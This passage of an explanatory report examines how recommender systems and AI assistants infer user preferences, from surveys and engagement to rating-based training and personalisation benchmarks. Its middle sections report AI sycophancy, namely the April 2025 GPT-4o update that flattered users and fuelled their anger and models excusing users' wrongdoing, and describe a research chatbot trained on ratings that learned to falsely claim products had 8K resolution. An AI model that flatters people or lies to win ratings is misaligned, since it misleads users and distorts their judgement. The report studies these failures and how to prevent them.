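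Surveys also have problems. Several of the workshop's participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people almost always choose 4 or 5. Platforms survey only a small sample, so they train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. A company can also test different wordings until one produces the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

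Even when people answer honestly about what they want to see, a feed based on their answers may be one they would not endorse. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's tweets by how much the person had said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the person's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. The researchers were choosing from only about 20 tweets per person, and a larger pool might include civil tweets from opponents that people would be glad to read.

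Settings are no more reliable as a guide to preferences. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a lawsuit, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn that option on, while 35 per cent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Anyone inferring preferences from the setting would conclude in the first case that almost nobody wants to hide likes, and in the second that about a third of people do.

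Many platforms therefore use several signals together. Five of the seven at the workshop already included predicted survey answers in their rankings. Most also gave weight to quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for example as clickbait or as coming from a trustworthy source. Engagement data can also be used to score quality. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from politically mixed audiences tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Cunningham and colleagues think that better quality scores and wider use of surveys about individual items are the most promising near-term improvements. An assistant could use quality scores to judge whether a nursing lecture is accurate, but not whether Maya would be better off watching it tonight.

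Dropping engagement signals altogether has also had mixed results. When Facebook and Instagram put some users on a roughly newest-first feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The normal feeds also used quality scores, which probably account for their better sources, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dropping engagement.

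### Whether people come back

Return visits over months might be a better measure of benefit than time spent. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues gives a good reason to think so, because a user's impulsive part can prolong a session but the deliberate part decides whether to start one. Evidence from platforms also supports this. Facebook removed some of its quality scores for a random group of users, with the biggest effects on clickbait and on pages that exist to show adverts. After a month, this group viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to exceed the comparison group's. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and a test of that length would probably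 have favoured the clickbait and the tabloid-style videos.

But people will return to a service that does them very little good. In the cliffhanger example, Maya opens the app every evening while her benefit falls from 10 to 1, and only then gives up. Users with better alternatives will leave earlier, so a service with many users will see a drop in visitors as a warning before everyone has gone. With a single user, there may be no warning.

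Habit weakens the signal further. Over 70 per cent of the participants in the phone experiment said that they often or always check their phones as soon as they wake up, which probably involves little deliberation. People might also keep using an assistant because switching is inconvenient. After two years, Maya's assistant will know her shifts, her friends' allergies and her exam dates, and she would lose all of that by switching to a rival. She might stay even if she thinks the rival is better.

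Return visits are therefore most informative when a person can leave easily, has good alternatives and needs the service indefinitely, as with music or groceries. Even then, return visits are the company's measure of success, and it earns money from them whether or not they help the user. Trials in which people stop using a platform test the benefit more directly. The company's interest differs most clearly from the user's when the user's goal has an end. If an assistant helps Maya pass her exams by June, she will stop asking it about nursing in July, and a chart of return visits will look the same as if she had given up.

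## Asking people, and learning from their ratings

Maya's assistant can ask her a single question to learn what a chart of her return visits doesn't show. If she stops opening her nursing notes in July, it can ask whether she passed or gave up. It can also ask whether she watched videos on those 24 evenings because the material is dull or because she was tired. Believing her answer still requires a normative assumption, but most people would readily accept it.

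Language models also often infer broad, generic preferences from people's interactions, as Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues report in *PREDICT*. An assistant might conclude that Maya likes to relax in the evening, which is true of nearly everyone. People seem to prefer being asked, too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of personalised chatbots and found them more favourable to methods that ask for their preferences or judgements than to methods that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

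### Four ways of asking

An assistant can interview Maya with open questions, such as "What would you like your evenings to look like by spring?" It can show her examples, such as two possible weekly timetables, and have her choose. It can ask a narrow clarifying question, such as whether she wants to keep Fridays free. It can also invite her to write a standing instruction, a rule that it applies from then on. ChatGPT has a feature for this called custom instructions.

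*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of these methods, using 388 people and GPT-4. The tasks were to recommend online articles, judge when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and decide which email addresses a web form should accept. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's open questions, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples it had invented. Others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, which is close to a standing instruction. GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to new cases. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to the person's real answers, compared with its estimates before it knew anything about them.

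GPT-4's questions and examples beat the paragraph participants wrote about themselves in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in all three tasks, though the difference in the bread task could be chance. Open questions worked especially well for articles. Participants generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing the paragraph, and often less tiring. With only 20 to 30 people using each method in each task, the study was too small to show which kind of question is best, but the results suggest that a few minutes of questions are a good substitute for asking people to describe themselves unaided.

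### Choosing the next question

In that study, GPT-4 picked its questions by following a written instruction to be informative. An assistant can also calculate which question it expects to learn most from. Suppose Maya's assistant has four explanations for the evenings of videos and thinks them equally likely: she is too tired after work, her flat is too noisy in the evening, she finds the material dull, or she no longer wants the certificate. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so four equally likely explanations make two bits. The expected information from a question is

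uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the explanation is known

The assistant might ask Maya whether she still wants the certificate. She would say yes under three of the explanations and no under the fourth. It might ask whether she would like a free Saturday morning to study. She should say yes if she is tired or her flat is noisy, and no under the other two explanations, but suppose that under each explanation she would give the expected answer only 90 per cent of the time. Or it might ask whether she prefers tea or coffee.

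| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty once the explanation is known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the certificate? | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| Would you be glad of a free Saturday to study? | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Tea or coffee? | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The assistant should ask about the certificate. The subtraction matters for questions like the one about drinks, whose answer is as hard to predict as any but has nothing to do with her studying.

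The result depends heavily on how the assistant expects Maya to answer. She might be embarrassed to admit that she had lost interest. If she would say yes half the time in that case, the question about the certificate would provide only 0.29 bits of information on average, and the question about Saturday would be better. If she then said yes to the Saturday question, the assistant would raise the probabilities of tiredness and noise from 25 to 45 per cent each and lower those of the other two explanations to 5 per cent each.

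In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had language models do this calculation themselves. The model lists possible explanations, discards any that contradict earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions, estimates how likely each answer would be under each explanation, and asks the question expected to give the most information. It repeats these steps after each reply. The discarding step matters because even GPT-4o often proposed explanations that contradicted earlier answers.

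With this method, GPT-4o guessed the right animal in 93 per cent of games of 20 Questions, against 45 per cent when the researchers only told it to ask good questions. When it picked the question that seemed most informative from the same kind of list, without doing the arithmetic, it succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The method also helped models learn users' taste in films with five questions, but the improvement was much smaller. Language models played the users in that test, and such stand-ins can mislead. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, it reproduced their overall ranking of the chatbots, but its accuracy on individual judgements was far lower than the participants' own consistency.

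The calculation also can't favour a question about an explanation that isn't on the list. If Maya has stopped studying because her mother is ill, and the list doesn't include that, the assistant will keep asking about noise and Saturdays. An open question such as "What's been getting in the way?" might reveal the reason immediately, but it would score poorly, if it could be scored at all.

### Where answers fail

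People's answers depend on the wording and timing of the question, as the platforms' surveys about anger and the snack experiment in Amsterdam showed. An assistant can ask Maya on Sunday about studying on Wednesday, ask again on Wednesday night, and keep both answers, but it still has to decide which one to act on.

People also state general rules that they don't follow when judging specific cases. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In that task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse after it had read people's written preferences, although this may have been chance. Standing instructions are especially prone to this error because people write them in advance. If Maya tells her assistant never to mention studying after nine, she is probably not thinking of the night before her exam.

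A harder problem is that people can't state a preference about something they don't know exists. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a first-time hiker buying boots, who may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Asking how deep the lugs should be is useless until somebody explains what they do. The paper borrows a scheme from economics that sorts product features by whether buyers can state a preference when asked, need to see examples first, or need an explanation first. Maya could say straight away how much she wants to earn. She might need to see a ward's rota before she knew how she felt about night shifts, and an explanation of accreditation before she cared whether her course had it.

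To check this scheme, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. For each feature, people could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. After getting help, they stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases when they had asked for examples and 75 per cent when they had asked for an explanation. The study was small and counted any written answer, so it shows that people could give an answer after getting help, but not that they would have been happier with the sweater.

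The researchers then tested five leading language models as shopping assistants for clothes, films and books. Each simulated shopper had a target item taken from real records of what people had bought, watched or read. At the start, a clothes shopper had preferences about roughly 4 of the 37 features that applied to the item, and developed others only if the assistant used the right method for each. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the shopper to the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start, and 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to draw them out. Without the list, no model exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three categories. The models could find the items, but they gave too few examples and explanations, and their reports left out features the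 shopper needed in order to choose.

Unlike real shoppers, the simulated ones never forgot anything or changed their minds, which should have made the task easier. The test also assumes that there was a right item before the conversation started. That is reasonable for a sweater somebody really bought. But if Maya has no view of night shifts until her assistant shows her a rota, the choice of rota may partly determine her view. This raises the separate question of how an assistant can inform people without steering them.

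Explanations and examples also take time, and people's patience is limited. Saracay and colleagues capped each conversation at 20 questions and 10 items, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people tolerate before they drop out. Designers can make questions easier to answer, but easy questions tend to be about small things. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs one questioning model to ask one question per turn, offer ready-made answers such as "brief", "moderate" and "detailed", and ask how people want information presented. With this method, the assistant would learn how long Maya likes her explanations. Whether a more important question is worth interrupting her for depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

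### What a rating measures

Rating an answer takes one tap, so companies can collect ratings from people who wouldn't sit through an interview. They turn the ratings into scores using the same formula that described Maya's evenings, then train chatbots to give answers that score well.

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether she can skip studying tonight. One possible reply says she has worked hard and deserves a rest, while another points out that her exam is in nine days and suggests twenty minutes of revision. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the reassuring reply, the formula scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would then reassure her nearly every time, rather than 60 per cent of the time, so training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. Companies use other training signals to limit this effect.

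The raters don't know how the exam went. They can judge only what they see, such as whether the reply is clear, kind and confident, so an immediate rating measures the impression the reply made. That rating is a fair guide to the quality of a summary of a document the rater has just read, because the rater has everything needed to check it. It is a less reliable guide for advice, because most of what matters happens later.

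In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings mostly taught a model what people in general like. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbots' answers, about 45 each. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of a small language model, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and one that also learned a separate setting for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people, in 52 countries, talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one that had a written description of them. People preferred the two trained versions to the others, but the personal version did only slightly better than the pooled one. Forty-five ratings may be too few to show what sets one person apart.

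Training on ratings also made the models wordier, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people or agreed with them too readily. People rewarded these traits in conversations lasting a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry about the traits' long-term effects, which the trial didn't measure.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began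 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of the thumbs signal alone, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

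Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call". The user trial could not have caught the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the model had become too good at producing answers people liked.

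OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same episode, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but doesn't explain how the company would measure it.

### Flattery and judgement

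A flattering answer might be harmless if people discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They first found that, on general requests for advice, 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of them.

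Two experiments measured the effect on people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told either to justify or to condemn their actions. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

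| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The figures compare people who used the flattering model with people who used the critical one. The first group also trusted their model more, by 6 to 9 per cent, and were about as likely as the second to call it objective or fair. They therefore seem not to have noticed the flattery, and a company could not have detected it from their ratings.

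In the live conversations, the researchers compared the agreeable model with one they had told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with a neutral adviser. Some of the gap may therefore come from people being put off by harsh criticism, and the study can't separate the two effects without a group that talked to no model. The live conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. And the researchers measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, not what they did. The experiments show fairly convincingly that a model's attitude can shift people's view of their own conduct, and that people give better ratings to the model that agrees with them. They give weaker evidence that flattery made people's judgement worse. That evidence is clearest in the imagined disputes,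 where the forum had already given a verdict.

### Rating after the consequences

To avoid having people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a company could ask them to rate it afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this without waiting for the real outcome. After the chatbot gives advice, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice, and the company trains the chatbot on those ratings.

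One experiment trained a chatbot on ratings in an invented online shop. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that lacks a required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when an $800 one would do scores 0.8. Language models played the customers and raters during training. When they rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while their scores fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the raters saw whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and scores rose together.

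Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of chatbot. Each person was also assigned a requirement, and they rated the service before and after learning whether they had bought the right thing.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
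| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects whether buyers returned what they had bought. Before people learned the outcome, their ratings barely indicated which chatbot was misleading them.

The simulated outcome is still a language model's guess. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even when the guess is inaccurate, because the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the user. Exaggerating therefore can't improve the outcome that the rater sees, so training doesn't reward it. This is a good argument about honesty, but a chatbot trained on wrong outcomes may still give bad advice. Suppose that for someone like Maya, finishing a nursing course is worth 3 and dropping out is worth −2. If the simulator assumes that 70 per cent of people finish, enrolling looks worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. If only 30 per cent finish, it is worth −0.5,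 and the chatbot will have learned to recommend a course that leaves most people worse off.

In the shop, the simulator only had to check a list of features against a requirement the researchers had written down. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. Waiting for the real outcome would avoid relying on a simulated one, but by the time Maya can say whether nursing suited her, she will have had thousands of replies from her assistant, and one late rating can't show which of them helped. A simulator could predict her rating tonight, but it would have to assume what kind of nurse she would become and how she would feel about it.

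## Testing assistants on preferences recorded in their history

Researchers can test whether an assistant remembers and uses what a user has already told it without waiting to see whether the user reaches a long-term goal. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A model gets a record of someone's past messages, clicks or purchases, then a new request, such as one for a dinner recommendation. Its response is marked correct if it fits the preference assigned to that person in the answer key.

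### Keeping a record of the user

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to store a record and supply some of it with each new request. The most direct method is to supply the whole record, up to the limit on how much text the model can read at once. To process less text, the assistant can save short notes, such as "taking a nursing course", when something seems worth keeping. It can also rewrite a running summary of the user in the background after each conversation, or store the whole record and retrieve a few entries for each request, usually those closest to it in meaning.

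Retrieval and summarization use less compute, but each loses information. Suppose Maya asks for ideas for a free Saturday. Retrieval will probably find her old chats about day trips and miss the message about the certificate, because that message doesn't resemble a request for weekend ideas. A summary would include the certificate only if the model writing it selected that detail.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and the University of Pennsylvania, compared these methods on histories that averaged about 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Giving GPT-5.5 the full history took about 417,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,300 for a running summary and 3,600 for a commercial retrieval system. The overall scores were close, at 53.4, 49.4 and 48.8 per cent respectively, but they differed more on some tasks. When a user wanted to find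 an old post from a vague description, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8 with the full history and 6.2 with the summary. On questions about preferences that had changed, it scored 73.1 with the full history and 79.7 with the summary, perhaps because a summary drops outdated details along with useful ones.

Summaries can also accumulate errors, since each rewrite starts from the previous one. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of tasks for the same user and found that success generally fell as the series went on, more steeply when the models relied on stored memory. Compared with using the full history, self-written notes helped 14 of the 27 model configurations they tested and hurt 13, while retrieval helped 10 and hurt 17. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that most models do worse with memory. The five configurations that did best with the full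 history all did worse with either kind of memory.

### Stated and implied preferences

The easiest tests use a preference that the user has stated outright. For their benchmark PrefEval, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 1,000 preferences with help from language models and paired each with a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. In one item, the user says they avoid seafood because of an allergy and later asks which Japanese dishes to try. Unrelated conversations from real chat logs separate the two messages. An answer counts as correct if a second model judges that it respects the preference and is still helpful.

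Accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 30 after five exchanges on other subjects, and to close to zero in longer conversations. But the models often had the information and didn't apply it. On restaurant questions after ten exchanges, GPT-4o scored 7 per cent, but 98 per cent when the researchers added one sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences. After 300 exchanges, the same reminder raised GPT-4o's score only from 5 to 23 per cent, but raised o1-preview's from 14 to 98. Companies have since replaced these models, and designers can build the reminder into an assistant, so the low scores are weak evidence about current products.

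People also imply preferences without stating them. In another version of the seafood item, the user looks at four dinner suggestions and turns down the one with shrimp and crab. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of expressing a preference. Their invented users state it directly, mention it in passing, hint at it, for example with a rhetorical question, or reveal it through experiences described over several conversations. The seven models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generally did worse as the preference became less explicit and the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, they did worse when more of the unrelated material came after the preference. They also had more trouble applying a preference to a new subject, such as inferring that someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might want eco-friendly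 cleaning products.

The form of the question also affected the scores. When given four options, the models scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers showed the same options one at a time and asked whether each was suitable, most scores fell closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For a user who dislikes seafood, for example, three of the four options contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user.

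A preference may also apply only in some situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Each of its 756 test items contains eight earlier conversations, in which a simulated user comments on a chatbot's drafts until satisfied. The model must then work out which preference applies to a new request.

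Graders break the true preference and the model's answer into parts and compare them. If the true preference has three parts and the model lists four, of which two match, its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 67 per cent. None of the ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, exceeded 50 per cent precision or 65 per cent recall. Models that inferred preferences better also wrote responses that better satisfied those preferences (correlation 0.76).

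### One item from start to finish

In one test item from *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026), an invented user has looked for a cheap restaurant, chosen an attraction with free entry and rented a compact car. The user then says, "Book a flight for my trip." The booking program needs a cabin class, which no earlier conversation mentions, so the model has to infer it from the user's earlier choices. The expected answer is economy.

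That key depends on several decisions. The researchers defined a preference for low cost as a set of choices across different services, including the three above and economy flights. Nineteen annotators checked the groupings for cost, with about 90 per cent agreement. The researchers then assembled histories, partly from conversations by unrelated people, and added some conversations that suggest the opposite preference. The user counts as preferring low cost if the cheap choices outnumber the expensive ones.

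We can estimate how often economy would be right for a real person. Suppose half of travellers are thrifty and pick the cheap option 80 per cent of the time, while the rest pick it half the time. Three cheap choices multiply the odds that this user is thrifty by (0.8/0.5)³, or about 4.1, so the probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The chance that they want economy is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

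If they had also rented a large car on another trip, it would be 0.69, and the answer key would still be economy because most of their choices would still be cheap. About a quarter of such users would have wanted something else, perhaps because they ate cheaply to afford a better seat. An assistant that booked economy without checking would get full marks here but annoy those users.

Given the full history and no other clues in the request, GPT-5 scored 52.7 out of 100 when the missing detail had come up repeatedly in the past, 48.1 when it had come up once, and 21.2 when it never had, as with the flight. Retrieval lowered the last score to 17.5. Yoon and colleagues did better with a method that keeps a written hypothesis about the user, such as "prefers affordable options". After each conversation, a model proposes a new version, checks it against the entire record, and revises it if the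 record doesn't support it. This raised the scores to 82.3, 76.2 and 39.9. The method is promising for an assistant because the user could read the hypothesis and correct it.

### Being given a preference and having to infer it

An assistant can make a wrong booking because it inferred the wrong preference or because it failed to use the right one. Chen and colleagues separated these errors in VitaBench 2.0, which tests whether models can carry out tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, created 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences and scattered evidence of those preferences through simulated chats, browsing records and order records. GPT-4.1 simulated the users and graded the results.

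Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3 per cent of tasks with the full history, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34 per cent of tasks. The median configuration completed 36 per cent. When the models were told the correct preferences for each task, the average rose from 46.0 to 51.2 per cent for the Claude models and from 44.1 to 52.7 per cent for the DeepSeek models. Nearly half the tasks still failed, so perfect inference would have prevented only a small share of the failures.

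This contrasts with the shopping test described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time once it had the full list of preferences. That list described one product, whereas an agent in VitaBench has to combine the preferences with the request and complete the task using booking and ordering tools. In the VitaBench tests, DeepSeek's models often ignored a preference they should have used and picked a popular or highly rated item.

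Some tasks also depended on a fact that was in neither the history nor the request. Maya might want a light dinner before a night shift and a large one otherwise, so the assistant has to find out which shift she is working. The Claude models averaged 27.4 per cent on these tasks and often went ahead without the missing information.

### What shoppers went on to buy

All these users are invented, or assembled from other people's conversations. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real shoppers on a video platform with a built-in shop. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Each of the 5,648 cases has up to 60 days of viewing and shopping history, a search, and the products the person looked at before buying one within 30 minutes. The model has to pick the purchased product from an average of about 14 candidates, so random guessing would succeed about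 7 per cent of the time.

From each session, the researchers used the earliest search that fitted the purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the last specific search, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table shows how often GPT-5.2's first choice was the product the person bought.

| | No history | 60 past records |
|---|---|---|
| Early, vague search | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| Later, specific search | 33.4% | 37.4% |

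A more specific search helped GPT-5.2 more than having 60 records of the user's past behaviour did. That is a good reason to ask people what they want, though the shoppers wrote the more specific searches after looking around and may have formed their preferences in the meantime. History was more useful to UniSAR, a recommender that the researchers trained on the platform's data. With the shopper's history, its score on vague searches rose from 14.1 to 25.9 per cent, level with the language models.

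When the researchers replaced the other products the person had considered with random ones, GPT-5.2 picked the right product 95.9 per cent of the time, even from a vague search. It was matching a search for clothes to the only clothes on the list. The same model can therefore score 96 or 26 per cent for the same users depending on the alternatives, so a high score means little unless the alternatives are known.

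This answer key is better than an invented one for testing prediction because it records what real people bought. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted, because purchases also depend on what the platform displayed and what was in stock, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The cases include only people who bought within half an hour and had used the platform every day for the previous month, so they leave out slow decisions such as Maya's choice of a nursing course.

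### Lasting interests and passing needs

An assistant with a long record of a user's activity has to decide which parts still apply. Someone who searches for hospital car parks for a week may be visiting a relative, and suggestions about parking would be unwelcome a month later. Jiang and colleagues separate lasting preferences from passing ones by the amount of evidence. An explicit action, such as a like, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points, or 50 if the evidence is implicit, and a passing one needs 3.

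PersonaMem-v3's data cover 30 days, so its "long-term" preferences are ones that a user showed many times in a month. That is a much weaker claim than the one companies make when they promise to help over months and years. Even so, the eight configurations, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only between 44.9 and 60.3 when they had to rank posts before and after a passing interest ended.

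In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction using two months of real phone records from 91 Android users. A program scored each action by how often the person had done something similar and whether the time and setting were consistent. Annotators then sorted the candidate actions into one-off needs, preferences and routines, which gave 775 examples of preferences and 215 of routines. About 15 per cent of the routines were signing in to apps, and some users had no clear routine at all.

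Frequency is a reasonable guide to which music app someone uses, but a poor guide to interests that matter over years, because people act on many of them only rarely. A system relying on frequency would treat Maya's 24 evenings of videos as a routine and her exam registration as a one-off.

When a preference changes, the benchmarks generally treat the latest version as correct. In a third of the items by Kim and colleagues, the user once held the opposite preference, and the model has to follow the new one. This makes sense for preferences such as how someone likes a report written. But under the same rule, a model should drop Maya's nursing goal even if only her rotating shifts had put her off it. None of the answer keys distinguishes a change of mind from giving up on something that has become difficult.

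### Who decides what is correct

The benchmarks get their correct answers in three ways. Designers write them, annotators judge them from a record, or researchers take them from what people did next.

| Benchmark | The users | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, by Zhao and colleagues | Invented | The researchers wrote it with help from language models |
| CUPID, by Kim and colleagues | Invented | A language model wrote it, and annotators checked that the conversations revealed it |
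| RealPref, by Guo and colleagues | Invented | A language model wrote it |
| MPT, by Yoon and colleagues | Partly assembled from separate conversations | The preference that most of the user's relevant choices express |
| VitaBench 2.0, by Chen and colleagues | Invented | The researchers wrote it |
| AndroidIntent, by Lyu and colleagues | Real | Annotators judged it from phone records |
| APeB, by Yang and colleagues | Real | What the person bought |
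| PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues | Resampled from pools of about ten real people | For ranking a feed, what the user engaged with next; for many other tasks, a profile that a language model inferred |

The person whose preferences are in question didn't confirm the answer in any of these tests. In PersonaMem-v3 nobody could, because each user is a mixture of several people, and GPT-5.5 supplied the career, personality and private worries. A high score on an invented user shows that a model can find a preference the designers put in a history and, in some tests, act on it. A model needs this skill to help Maya, but a high score doesn't show that it would be right about her, since her record may not contain a clear preference to find.

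When the answer key comes from later behaviour, a high score shows that the model can predict that behaviour. In the main ranking task by Jiang and colleagues, the model must rank a post that the user soon engaged with above 15 others. By the usual formula for their measure, a random order would score about 18, and the best configuration scored 35.3. A higher score would mean a better forecast of engagement, which is a flawed measure of what people want.

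Which assistant scores higher can depend on the answer key. If the key is what Maya did, an assistant that suggested videos every evening scores 80 per cent and one that always suggested studying scores 20 per cent. If the key is the goal she stated, the first scores zero and the second scores 100 per cent.

The benchmarks also disagree about whether an assistant should mention the preferences it uses. Guo and colleagues rate an answer higher for awareness when it mentions the preference it relies on. Jiang and colleagues count it as a failure when an assistant says "I know you like X" or brings up private matters where they don't belong.

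None of these benchmarks checks whether a preference is good for the person. Some of the preferences protect people's health, such as avoiding an allergen, but an assistant would score just as well for following a harmful one. Jiang and colleagues also count some attempts to help as errors. In one of their examples of excessive personalisation, an assistant answers a question about buying a car with a lecture about preparing for a presentation. Most users would agree that this is an error, and Maya would find it just as tiresome if her assistant mentioned her exam whenever she wanted a film. But a model trained to score well on such tests would learn when to keep quiet about her goals without learning when raising them would help her.

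The same questions apply to the "Personal Superintelligence Index" that Meta cited in October 2026. A score on it would be evidence that an assistant serves people's long-term interests only if the index had a stated standard for those interests and checked the answers against real people's lives.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. Researchers with real user records could show people the preferences inferred from those records and ask them to mark which are right, which used to be right, and which they would rather not have. This would produce an answer key that users had confirmed, though it would cover only their preferences, not their long-term interests.

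## Predicting the choices of real people

Researchers can also test a language model's predictions about a real person. They give the model data on that person, instruct it to answer questions as the person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Companies call a model used this way a digital twin, and several startups sell twins to firms that want to know how customers would react without asking them. When Maya is busy or asleep, her assistant could use a good twin of her to predict what she would say.

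### Interviewing a thousand people

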